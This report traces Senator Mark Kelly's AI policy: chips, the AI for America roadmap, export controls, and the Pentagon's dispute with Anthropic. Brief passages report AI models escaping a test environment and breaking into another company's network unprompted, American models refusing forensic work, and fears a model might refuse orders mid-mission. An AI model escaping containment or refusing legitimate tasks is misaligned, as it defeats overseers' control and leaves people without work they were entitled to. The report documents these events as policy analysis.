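# Mark Kelly on AI, National Security and Competition with China

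## From semiconductors to the "AI for America" roadmap, 2021 to September 2025

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, argues that the United States must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). He thinks this requires trained workers, enough electricity, public trust and human control of weapons. He has made parts of this case since 2021, first in interviews about weapons and semiconductors, then in *AI for America*, a policy roadmap his Senate office released on 17 September 2025, and later in bills.

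Kelly entered the Senate in December 2020 after a career as a military pilot and astronaut. He flew 39 combat missions in Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq, and later made four space shuttle flights, according to *About Mark*, his office's biography. In between, in 1994, he graduated from the Navy Test Pilot School and earned a master's degree in aeronautical engineering, according to Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense* (2025).

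Kelly sits on the Senate Armed Services and Intelligence committees, which both deal with AI and China. Armed Services oversees the Pentagon and writes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. Intelligence oversees the spy agencies. Within Armed Services, Kelly chaired the subcommittee on emerging threats and capabilities in 2022, and by 2025 he was the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that handles most Army and Air Force programs. Intel and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) have both put large chip factories in Arizona, the state he represents, so a policy that brings chipmaking to the United States serves both his security argument and his voters' economic interests.

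### Chips and weapons, 2021 to 2022

When Kelly joined the Senate Armed Services Committee, its witnesses were already describing AI and chips as part of the same contest with China. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the committee on 23 February 2021 that the United States and China both depended on Taiwan and South Korea for semiconductors, and that China meant to catch up in AI "relatively soon" (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on Emerging Technologies*, 2021).

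Kelly made a similar case himself that October, at an event that Axios covered in *Sen. Kelly*. He said the United States was "playing catch up" with China on hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound), AI and machine learning. He presented new weapons as a way to prevent war, because an adversary that expects to lose any engagement has good reason not to start one. "I think in general, we want to keep the person in the loop," he said, meaning that a person must approve an action before a system carries it out. He said people would help to avoid mistakes, and he did not want to hand life-and-death decisions to AI. This was a general preference, and his bills on autonomous weapons did not come until 2026.

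In the same interview, Kelly said America had once made 40% of the world's semiconductors and now made about 12%, which left it reliant on places like Taiwan for parts that go into everything from fighter jets to vacuum cleaners. His figures are broadly accurate. Defense Daily put the earlier share at 37% in 1990, so the fall took some three decades. But the 12% covers chips of every kind, and it understates the dependence for AI, which needs the most advanced ones, with features smaller than 14 nanometers. When Defense Daily reported on the matter in 2022, only TSMC and South Korea's Samsung had built chips below 10 nanometers.

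Congress responded with the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022. A release from Kelly's office, *Sen. Kelly's Landmark Microchip Manufacturing Bill Signed Into Law*, called him "a chief negotiator" of the law. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, supported the substance of that description when he told the Senate that Kelly had been "a major advocate for getting these chip programs done" (Congressional Record, *CHIPS Act of 2022*, 2022). Schumer traced the programs themselves to work that he, John Cornyn and other senators began before Kelly arrived. Kelly worked mainly on the funding. He negotiated a $52 billion deal with Cornyn and Mark Warner to fund the programs, as he told the House and Senate negotiators in *Kelly Speaks on Importance of His Microchip Manufacturing Plan*, another release from his office. He also pushed for the 25% tax credit for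 chip factories that ended up in the law.

Kelly made three security arguments for the law. The first was that weapons need chips, so a country that cannot make them depends on others to fight. The second was the risk of tampering. Kelly said some chips bound for American weapons went through China for testing because the United States lacked the capacity to test them. "I mean, that doesn't make any sense," he told Yahoo! Finance in July 2022, in an interview that his office reprinted in *Ahead of Senate Vote, Sen. Kelly Discusses His Microchip Manufacturing Plan*. The third was that AI and hypersonic missiles both require the best chips in the world. He made this argument at an Arizona State University forum covered by Defense Daily, where he said China had in some cases overtaken the United States in those fields.

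Senator Bernie Sanders objected that the law gave public money to companies rich enough to build their own factories. Kelly replied that the factories would bring tens of thousands of well-paid jobs, that the workers would pay taxes, and that national security required the factories in any case. He also pointed to the conditions on the money, which bar recipients from building or expanding certain advanced chipmaking in countries that threaten American security. The Commerce Secretary must regularly review which technologies the ban covers so that it keeps pace with US export controls, which restrict the goods, software and technology that may go to foreign countries or nationals.

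### The roadmap's argument for American leadership

By September 2025 Kelly had turned from the chips that run AI to its effects on society. "AI for America", a policy paper rather than a bill, argues that sharing AI's benefits would help keep America in the lead. Large AI companies would pay into a federal fund, which would train workers and help build power supply so that households do not carry the cost. People would then trust AI and use it more, which would sustain the American lead. Kelly describes this as a cycle, since wider use would increase demand for the industry's products. Some of these steps have much more evidence behind them than others.

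"AI for America" starts from the premise that the United States already has an "early and commanding lead" in AI. Kelly cites no source for this, and it seems inconsistent with his 2021 remark about "playing catch up." The earlier remark was about military technology, while the later one is about the AI industry as a whole, which had changed a great deal in four years. But he does not explain how the country went from catching up to leading, which would have helped readers judge what sustains a lead. He attributes America's earlier technological successes to a strong middle class, good schools and bold public investment, and argues that AI companies now strain those same foundations.

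Hence the AI Horizon Fund, which Kelly wants to finance with money from the companies that gain most from AI. He has in mind chiefly the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The fund would spend its money without waiting for Congress's yearly appropriations. Kelly lists three possible bases for the companies' payments:

- their large-scale use of public resources such as power, water and land
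- their profits from advertising tools that run on AI
- windfall revenues from AI

He calls the list a starting point and does not give a rate, a total or an estimate of how the payments would affect the companies' ability to compete.

Kelly justifies the fund by the "enormous profits" of leading AI companies, again without a source. The news outlet Puck disputed this at once, saying that few big technology companies besides chipmakers such as Nvidia were making profits from AI at the time. Kelly's office reproduced the passage in *In the News*, its collection of reactions to the roadmap. The objection matters more for a levy on advertising profits, which would raise nothing until there were profits, than for a charge on electricity or water, which would raise money even from a company losing billions. The charge on resources is therefore more dependable, but it would also add most directly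 to the cost of building data centers, which Kelly wants America to build quickly.

The roadmap's fund would have companies pay the public for the workers and infrastructure they need, whereas under the CHIPS Act of 2022 the public paid companies to build in America. Kelly still holds up the CHIPS Act as a model because in both cases government and industry invest together in a technology that matters to the country.

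Kelly bases his account of the effect on workers on a 2023 estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, that 12 million Americans could change occupations by 2030. The estimate covers moves between occupations as demand for labor grows in some fields and shrinks in others, not 12 million lost jobs. Kelly would spend the fund's money on union apprenticeships, community college courses, training at work, and more generous unemployment insurance for people whose jobs disappear. Training also supports leadership, because an industry without skilled workers will stall.

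The weakest point in the argument is whether retraining works on this scale, as Kelly partly concedes. He writes that Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, "too often failed workers" and had too little money. His main example of success is Quick Start, a ten-day course at Arizona community colleges that prepares people for semiconductor jobs. In a speech on the CHIPS Act, which his office excerpted in *Sen. Kelly Discusses CHIPS and Science Act*, he had described one graduate, a single mother who had been out of work for more than a year. She found the course through an advertisement in her spam folder and became a technician at Intel. The roadmap includes no figures on how many graduates find work or keep it. The course also trains people for an industry that was expanding with federal money, which is easier than finding new careers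 for office workers whose old ones have disappeared.

The figures on electricity are firmer. Data centers use about 4% of the nation's power, up from less than 2% in 2018, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The research organizations Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the share could reach 12% by 2030. Kelly puts the need at more than 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity within five years, ten times New York City's average consumption. A further claim, which the larger argument does not depend on, is that the number of leased data centers has grown 17-fold in five years. It deserves more caution because it rests on an article by the investment firm Blackstone that promotes the sector as an investment opportunity.

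Utilities usually finance new plants by raising prices for all their customers, so a town's households can end up paying for a data center's power. In the roadmap, Kelly states the principle that communities must not bear that burden. His detailed recommendation is weaker. It calls for utilities to recover their costs without "disproportionately impacting" the places that host data centers, which leaves room for households to pay something. He similarly said in public that taxpayers should not carry all of the infrastructure costs alone.

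In Kelly's argument, public trust is the last step before leadership in AI. He cites a 2025 survey report from the accounting firm KPMG, which found that only 41% of Americans are willing to trust AI. He mentions chatbots that endanger teenagers' mental health and criminals who use AI for fraud, and concludes that people will stop adopting AI if developers treat safety as an afterthought. He proposes rigorous testing before a model is released. One option is mandatory red-teaming, in which trusted bodies such as the national laboratories, with support from the fund, would try to make a system misbehave. This goes further than an earlier bill his office described in *Kelly, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Enhance Consumer Literacy*, which would have created a national literacy strategy and a media campaign to teach consumers about AI but required nothing of the companies that make it.

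The 41% figure shows that most Americans are wary, but not that wariness slows adoption. Kelly notes in the same sentence that AI has become part of daily life and work for many Americans, so people evidently use tools they do not trust. He also offers no evidence that government testing would raise the figure. His argument is plausible, especially for hospitals, banks and public agencies that must answer for what their systems do, but he asserts, without demonstrating, that trust leads to adoption and that adoption at home leads to leadership abroad. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, whose comment Kelly's office also collected, seems to have judged the paper about right when he welcomed its emphasis on the skills, energy and infrastructure behind the American advantage and called it "a good starting point".

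### China on the stage and in the text

On the day the roadmap was released, Kelly presented it at Axios' AI+ DC Summit in Washington and gave a more familiar reason for it, competition with China. Axios' *Mark Kelly* quotes him as calling China "another rather huge country" and saying that if the United States lacked the right framework to lead the world in AI, "they will — and we will fall behind."

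The roadmap hardly reflects this pitch. It mentions China once, in a recommendation on domestic supply chains in the chapter on workers. There Kelly writes that America should make its own chips, energy systems and other components, partly to keep its advances "out of the hands of adversaries like China". Elsewhere he refers only to "other nations" and global competition. He does not discuss export controls, although speakers at the same summit disagreed about selling advanced chips to China. He asks "How should AI be used on the battlefield?" but leaves the question open, along with others about children, crime and elections. He had gone further on military use in 2021, when he said he wanted a person in the loop.

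On stage, Kelly used China to convey urgency, but the policies he discussed were those in the roadmap. His office published four longer extracts from the conversation in *ICYMI*, and only one is about China. The others deal with the fund, the need to plan early and the retraining of workers, which Kelly called "the biggest thing". Discussing retraining, he spoke of avoiding a situation in which 10 million people have lost their jobs to AI, a starker picture than the roadmap's 12 million job transitions. He also gave companies a selfish reason to care, since they will have no customers if people have no jobs.

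Neither Kelly nor his office has explained the difference, but the two audiences account for much of it. The summit brought together executives, White House advisers and members of both parties, and Kelly said there that he hoped for Republican support. Competition with China had helped the CHIPS Act pass a divided Senate, and it was the one premise that nearly everyone in the room shared. The written roadmap was for people worried about jobs and electricity bills. Its press release, *Kelly Releases AI for America*, promises to make AI work "for All Americans, Not Just Big Companies" and does not mention China. The Teamsters union and the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS praised the plan. It also suited the Democrats, who were building a message about AI and workers for the 2026 midterm elections, as Axios reported on 19 September 2025, and Kelly was a possible presidential candidate for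 2028.

However, appealing to competition with China could not by itself settle disagreements over AI policy. Axios' summit newsletter of 18 September 2025 called the race with China "an all-purpose card" that can support almost any position on AI policy, and speakers at the summit used it to support different ones. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argued that beating China should come before regulating AI safety. Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, argued that America would lose the race if businesses and consumers did not trust its safety framework. Kelly's position is close to Singh's. He and Cruz disagree about what wins the race. Kelly's program makes sense if the lead depends on how widely a confident public and a trained workforce use AI, but his fund and his tests look like a handicap if it depends on how fast companies can build. The roadmap states the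 case for wide use well, but it has little evidence that would persuade someone who thinks speed matters more.

Later that year, in a speech at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Kelly said that strong safeguards could set American AI apart from its Chinese and Russian competitors. He also said that the United States should write the rules first so that allies would adopt them. Asked how America would persuade other countries, he said, "I think we'll have leverage there, I hope we do," as CyberScoop reported in *Investing in safe, secure AI is key to U.S. dominance*.

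He also began to attach security measures to the roadmap. With Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, he introduced a bill that would direct the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced American AI from theft and sabotage by foreign actors. His office said in *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* that the effort "stems from" AI for America, although the roadmap mentions keeping technology from China only once, in a remark about where America builds its chips and power equipment. Kelly was slower to propose legislation for the fund at the center of the plan. He told the summit audience that it would come "eventually", and a bill to create the fund followed in 2026.

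## Export controls on chips and AI models, 2025 to 2026

Kelly's roadmap, "AI for America", does not cover export controls. On 30 July 2025, seven weeks before he released it, he and twelve other Democratic senators accused President Trump of giving up America's advantages over China, in part by opening the way for sales of advanced AI chips. A year later, he and four colleagues made almost the opposite complaint in a letter, writing that the administration had cut off foreigners' access to American AI models so abruptly that customers might turn to Chinese ones.

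### How chip controls work

Developers train a frontier model on thousands of specialized chips that run together for weeks or months, and need more chips to run the finished model for users. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best of these chips and have them made mostly in Taiwan. According to a Senate resolution covered in Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025), China cannot yet make enough chips of that quality, despite investing more than $200 billion since 2014. A Chinese company that cannot buy American chips must therefore train smaller models or wait for Chinese factories to improve.

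How much time the controls gain depends on how hard they are to get around. Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, described the main ways around them at a hearing on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Some buyers smuggle chips or use intermediaries in third countries. Others import no chips and rent time on American ones in data centers in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Scott he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules.

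A president can also simply license the sale, and the senators were objecting to decisions of that kind in July 2025.

### Kelly's record on chip sales

By then the administration had decided to let Nvidia sell China the H20, an AI chip less powerful than the company's best. Nvidia was defending the sales against Democratic senators on the day of the joint statement, as Combs (2025) reported in *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China amid criticism from Democratic senators*. The senators cited press accounts that Trump had also frozen controls on other technologies in the hope of a trade deal and a visit to China.

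The signers included Chuck Schumer, Chris Coons of Delaware and Mark Warner of Virginia. They warned that Trump's concessions would bring about "Chinese leadership in artificial intelligence" and strengthen China's military, according to *Murray, Senate Colleagues Release Joint Statement to Raise Alarm*, from Senator Patty Murray's office. They added that he was getting little in return, since Beijing was tightening its own export controls. The statement's date comes from *Senators Kim, Coons and Colleagues Release Joint Statement Raising Alarm* (2025), from Senator Andy Kim's office. The joint statement commits Kelly to the view that selling China advanced AI chips helps its armed forces, but it does not establish which chips he would withhold.

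Kelly's position on the disputes that followed is less clear. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, adopted the "affiliates rule". It extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them, so that they could not buy through subsidiaries. Trump suspended the rule for at least a year as part of a trade deal with President Xi Jinping, and China suspended its controls on rare earth minerals.

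Ron Wyden of Oregon, Schumer and other Democrats protested the year-long pause in a letter of 12 November. They argued that it would give the affiliates time to rearrange their ownership and escape the rule if it returned, Nextgov reported in *Dem senators take umbrage with new China tech trade*. A White House spokesman answered that the administration had "a rigorous export control regime" and that Democrats had let technology go to rivals under President Biden. Wyden's office named eight signers in *Wyden, Schumer, Warren, and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*, and Kelly was not among them. Nextgov counted ten signers.

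On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Eight Democratic senators, among them Coons and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, called this "a colossal economic and national security failure" in *Bennet, Shaheen, Coons, National Security Democrats Statement on President Trump's Decision* (2025). Kelly did not sign, but that is weak evidence of what he thought, because Warner did not sign either and the next day criticized the administration's "haphazard and transactional approach" in *Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025).

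Months later it was still unclear how many H200s China would get. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in April 2026 that none had gone to China, and Coons wrote to him in May to ask for the number of licenses and shipments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). By November, Banking Committee members Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, were alleging that Nvidia had won approval to export hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips to China and that some of the buyers reportedly had links to the Chinese military, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026).

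Several bills would limit the president's control over such decisions, and Kelly was not among the first sponsors of the two strictest. Coons and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025. For at least 30 months, it would require the Commerce Department to deny export licenses to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea for any chip more powerful than those it already allowed them, according to Ricketts' office in *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025). The sponsors presented the bill as writing Trump's own limits into law, but he loosened those limits four days later.

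Banks and Warren followed in April 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to a summary by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), the bill would ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries and require 30 days' notice to Congress before Commerce licensed exports of other advanced chips. Banks got it into the Senate's version of the NDAA that July, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Kelly sits on the committee that writes the NDAA, but his membership is not evidence that he supported or opposed the provision.

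His position on the GAIN AI Act is also unclear. The bill would require companies exporting advanced AI chips to countries of concern to certify that American buyers had priority, according to AIP's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act*. In *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren welcomed the Senate's passage of it as an amendment because it would spare American startups from waiting in line behind Chinese technology giants. *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, a Brookings Institution critique, argues that regulators could second-guess a company's delivery forecasts and that foreign chipmakers would gain an advantage.

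The Chip Security Act is the one export bill Kelly has clearly backed. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors it, and Kelly became a cosponsor on 2 June 2026, after fifteen other senators from both parties, according to *Chip Security Act* by the bill tracker PRIA. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, exporters would have to equip restricted chips with a way to verify their location. Companies with export licenses would have to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they had credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Commerce and the Pentagon would also study further safeguards, such as checks on what work a chip is doing, and Commerce could later require them.

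The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling. A chip that Nvidia sells to a Chinese company under a valid license would be in an authorized location, so a senator could support the act and still favor H200 sales to China. In November 2026, Schumer called on Congress to pass it together with AI OVERWATCH and the MATCH Act, a bill to keep essential chipmaking machines out of China.

Kelly's own bill on chips and China is the *Chip EQUIP Act* (2025), which he introduced on 2 December 2025 with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would bar companies that receive federal chip subsidies from buying Chinese chipmaking equipment for ten years, as Wang and Chang reported in *US moves to bar CHIPS Act recipients from purchasing Chinese chipmaking equipment*. In a release from his Senate office backing an earlier version, Kelly said the country had to stop China "from compromising our microchip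 manufacturing facilities". The bill fits the roadmap's line about domestic supply chains, but it would protect American factories without directly slowing Chinese AI. The statement he signed in July 2025 remains the best guide to his view on lawful chip sales to China, the main dispute since late 2025.

### The case for selling

Nvidia argues that the United States gains when developers everywhere, including in China, build on American chips. "America wins when U.S. technology sets the global standard," a company spokesperson said in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip*. Programmers write software for the chips they have, and adapting it to another maker's chips takes time and money. Chinese chipmakers therefore have fewer customers to learn from when Chinese industry runs on Nvidia. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang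 has said that a ban would surrender the market to Chinese products that can already do much of what Nvidia's do, and he has called fears of military use overblown, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

The administration's approvals of the H20 and H200 are consistent with this reasoning, but its AI Action Plan conflicts with it. The plan describes denying adversaries advanced computing power as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security", a phrase Coons and his allies quoted in their resolution.

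Coons accepts that American technology should set the standard, but he wants the rest of the world to build on it while China goes without the best chips. Good evidence supports this position. The eight senators who opposed the H200 sale pointed out that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had called its lack of advanced American-designed chips the biggest obstacle to competing with American companies. Smuggling is further evidence, since few buyers would take the risk for Nvidia's chips if Chinese ones were good enough. China has been trying to replace foreign chips for more than a decade, so sales may not keep it dependent for long, whereas Chinese developers could use the chips immediately. Nvidia's argument is stronger for countries choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would speed up exports to allies.

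### Guarding and testing American models

Training is the most demanding use of chips, and a rival that steals a finished model avoids it. The rival needs only the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and enough computing power to run them. Kelly's bill with Todd Young addresses this risk by requiring the National Security Agency to write guidance. The guidance should cover theft of weights, employees who misuse their access, and cyberespionage, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. It would also include contingency plans for attacks on advanced AI systems. "If it's vulnerable, we're vulnerable," Kelly said of AI in a release from his office. The guidance would be only advice, though, so a company could ignore it if it found it too expensive to follow.

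Kelly has wanted the government to do more about testing AI models. In a Substack piece, he criticized Trump for abandoning an executive order that, according to news reports, would have let federal agencies evaluate some frontier models before release if the developers agreed. Kelly thought even this did not go "nearly far enough", and he blamed pressure from technology executives for Trump's retreat. He wrote that the United States could not lead if policy depended on "whichever billionaire gets the President on the phone last". Drawing on his years in the Navy and at NASA, where people test dangerous machines before working with them, he argued that such care does not hinder innovation. His office published excerpts in *Kelly Posts Piece on Trump Folding to Big Tech on AI*.

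The excerpts are undated, but Kelly wrote about the order as something that "would have" existed, so he very probably published the piece before 2 June 2026. On that day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets the government review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch. Participation is voluntary (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). With the order, Trump returned to something close to the step Kelly had called too modest. The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but it did not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it.

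### The June restrictions and the senators' letter

Ten days after signing an order that relied on companies' consent, the administration used compulsion. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Commerce cited a national security concern that it did not disclose, and later accounts described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. (The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was a separate matter.)

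The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models worldwide. On 26 June it restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce lifted the controls completely. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration.

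Kelly and four other Democrats, Kirsten Gillibrand, Coons, Adam Schiff and Warner, set out these events in a letter to six senior officials. Warner's office released it on 4 August as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators objected to secret standards and sudden decisions, but conceded that Commerce may have had real security concerns in June. They did not dispute that frontier models can be dangerous, and described a July case in which OpenAI's models, during an internal test, escaped their testing environment and broke into another company's network without being instructed to.

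The senators reasoned that a hospital or bank that builds its work around an American model needs to know the model will still be available next month. If Washington can switch it off without notice, customers and allied governments will plan around that risk, and developers may delay new products. Chinese models then look attractive because they are cheap and easy to obtain. Many are also open-weight, so a company can download them and run them on its own machines, beyond the reach of an American order. The senators warned that customers who switched would expose themselves to censorship, espionage and other security risks.

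The senators' evidence for a shift to China is weaker than their argument. They wrote that the share price of a Chinese AI lab on the US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June order. That suggests investors expected the lab to benefit, but share prices rise for many reasons, and the senators cited no customers who had switched. They also wrote that the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to use a Chinese model for its forensic work because American models refused to help. In that case an American product did lose out to a Chinese one, but the immediate cause was the American models' built-in caution, and the senators offered no evidence that fear of the government had produced it.

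Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they cost less and because engineers can adapt the downloaded weights to a particular task. DoorDash, the delivery company, plans to keep sensitive work with an American provider and use Chinese open-weight models for routine analysis. Bresnick agreed that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" makes matters worse. But if he is right about price, the clear rules that the senators want would win back only some of these customers. He also noted that Beijing might one day deny foreigners its best models, so switching to Chinese models may not protect a company from unpredictable government decisions.

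The senators' broadest claim was that Chinese models are "rapidly narrowing the performance gap" with American ones. They gave no test scores or dates, so a reader cannot tell how large they thought the gap was or how fast it was closing. The gap hardly matters for work like DoorDash's routine analysis, where a cheap model only has to be good enough, but it matters a great deal for cyber defense or scientific research, where a customer may need the best model available.

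They called for Congress to write the rules for evaluating frontier models into law, and in the meantime gave the administration 30 days to answer nine questions. They asked which legal powers it would use against foreign nationals living in the United States, how a company could appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release. They also asked whether the administration had considered that its actions might push users toward Chinese models. The letter marked a change of emphasis for Kelly. In the Substack piece he had complained that the government was doing too little to check new models, and now he was asking it to act by rules that companies could know in advance. The two demands are compatible, because a law could both require testing and specify the standards.

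### Whether the two positions fit together

Strict controls on chips are less obviously compatible with dependable access to models. The senators warn that customers whom America turns away will buy from China, and Nvidia makes the same argument for selling chips. The two cases differ in whether China can offer a good substitute. A Chinese lab that cannot get an H200 has to use a worse chip, whereas a German manufacturer that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one the same day. Chip controls also target China and a few other adversaries, but the June order covered citizens of every foreign country, including America's closest allies.

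Kelly has not laid out this reasoning himself. Coons, who signed both the July 2025 statement and the August 2026 letter with him, has come closest, by arguing for keeping the best chips from China while the world builds on American technology. This policy is consistent as long as Chinese chips stay well behind. If Huang is right that they can already do much of what Nvidia's chips can, the case for refusing sales weakens.

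The claim that the gap is narrowing also complicates the case for chip controls. If Chinese models have been catching up while the controls were in force, either restricted chips have still reached China or Chinese developers have learned to do more with fewer chips. Supporters can reply that China would have caught up faster without the controls, which is plausible but hard to prove.

Export controls on both chips and models would benefit from lasting rules. Trump's decisions on the H20, the affiliates rule and the H200 all came within about six months, whereas the SAFE Chips Act would have fixed the limits for at least 30 months. Models are harder to legislate for because a dangerous capability can be discovered suddenly. The senators accept that the government must be able to act quickly in such cases, so even the law they want would still allow another sudden suspension. They ask what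 the standards for emergencies are but don't propose any.

The senators also leave open whether people in China should be able to use the best American models. Chinese users already have models of their own, which, by the letter's reasoning, is a reason to keep them as customers. But the senators warn that frontier models can make cyberattacks and foreign intelligence work easier. That risk makes the best models seem more like the chips that Kelly and his colleagues wanted to keep out of China.

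## Military AI and the Armed Services Committee, 2026

Kelly argues for keeping advanced chips from China partly because of what the Chinese military could do with them. He expects adversaries to let AI position forces and fire weapons, and accepts that this may give them an advantage in battle that the United States will choose to forgo. He told an audience in Washington on 11 March 2026 that he did not want machines "making these decisions on their own to kill people" without a human in the loop, according to the transcript of Brookings' *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026).

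In 2021 Kelly had said he generally preferred to keep life-and-death decisions with people. At Brookings he added an exception, saying that people should control or monitor a weapon whenever they can, but that combat sometimes moves too fast for that and the military already makes allowances for it. "We're not Russia, we're not China or North Korea," he said, arguing that holding to a higher standard helps the United States with its allies and makes its military more effective. He also criticized Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for dismissing "stupid rules of engagement", arguing that such rules protect American troops as well as civilians.

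Days after the war with Iran began with American strikes on 28 February, Kelly asked Maj. Gen. Steven Marks at an Armed Services hearing whether AI was helping to choose targets. He was interested in LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone that can resist jamming on its own and, he believed, fly in swarms. Marks would not explain publicly how the drone works and offered a classified briefing.

Kelly then asked in general terms whether a person must decide to strike once a drone has identified a target, or whether the drone can attack by itself. Marks replied that any weapon has to comply with the law of armed conflict. Kelly doubted that this law had dealt with the problem and said Congress should write the rules, according to the transcript in his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*. The exchange produced no public information about targeting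 in Iran, but it showed that a general responsible for such systems would not say in the abstract whether a person has to approve a strike.

### The dispute with Anthropic

By then the Pentagon was in open conflict with Anthropic, which had been its only supplier of frontier models when the Trump administration took over the contract. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In February the two sides fell out over contract terms. Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Kelly agreed that people should stay in the loop where possible and said a contractor could reasonably set ethical limits, but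 he thought the two sides should have settled them at the start.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. The designation rests on section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the danger that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" national security systems. Hegseth gave the military 180 days to phase out Claude. Troops kept using it against Iran in the meantime, and on 24 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told the Senate that this use was "active right now".

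Kelly questioned Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, about that overlap, arguing that one of the Pentagon's two positions had to be wrong. He asked how the Pentagon could leave Claude with troops "one second longer" if it really could sabotage a mission or refuse an order in the middle of a fight. If Claude was safe enough for a shooting war, he asked, how could the department brand an American company under a law written for foreign spies?

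Michael answered the first part by saying that the Pentagon had stopped all updates from Anthropic and that the cloud company hosting the model had blocked access to the code, so nobody could change how it behaved during a battle. Kelly objected that the frozen code must then be safe. Michael disagreed because Anthropic's terms of service prohibited managing a battlefield, targeting an adversary's military infrastructure, directing the interception of a drone and developing weapons, and the model might be built to refuse these uses, which the military was avoiding.

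On the second part, Michael said that Anthropic had questioned whether the military misused its software in the Maduro raid, and that this, together with the terms, made it an unreliable partner. He took the agreement of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI to "all lawful use cases" as evidence that the Pentagon's terms were reasonable. Kelly asked how many had agreed after Anthropic lost its place. Michael said all of them had, since there had been only one provider before. He rejected the suggestion that they had learned what they had to sign from what happened to Anthropic, but then conceded that OpenAI might have seen an opportunity. The full exchange is in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon’s Decision*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office.

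Michael did better on the first part than Kelly's office suggests. A product can be tolerable for a few months, in a frozen version and for limited tasks, and still be a poor foundation for the next decade. He also made a sound case for having several suppliers, because the best model for a given job changes every few months. If Anthropic's terms were as broad as he described, the Pentagon had good reason to buy elsewhere. The terms he listed went well beyond the two limits that dominated the public argument, and Kelly did not challenge his list.

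Kelly won the argument about sabotage, however, because Michael gave a reason to change suppliers but no evidence of sabotage. Michael named no adversary or malicious act. He described a company that asked questions and openly declined certain work, whereas the statute is about hidden subversion. He also confirmed that Anthropic's questions about the raid had counted against it, which supports Kelly's complaint that the administration punishes people who raise concerns. Kelly did not prove that the other companies signed out of fear. He also didn't support his remark that Anthropic seemed to be the best supplier, and Michael replied that it depended on the task.

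If suppliers must accept "all lawful use cases," the limits on military AI depend on the law, and Congress had written very little law on the subject.

### The directive and Kelly's two bills

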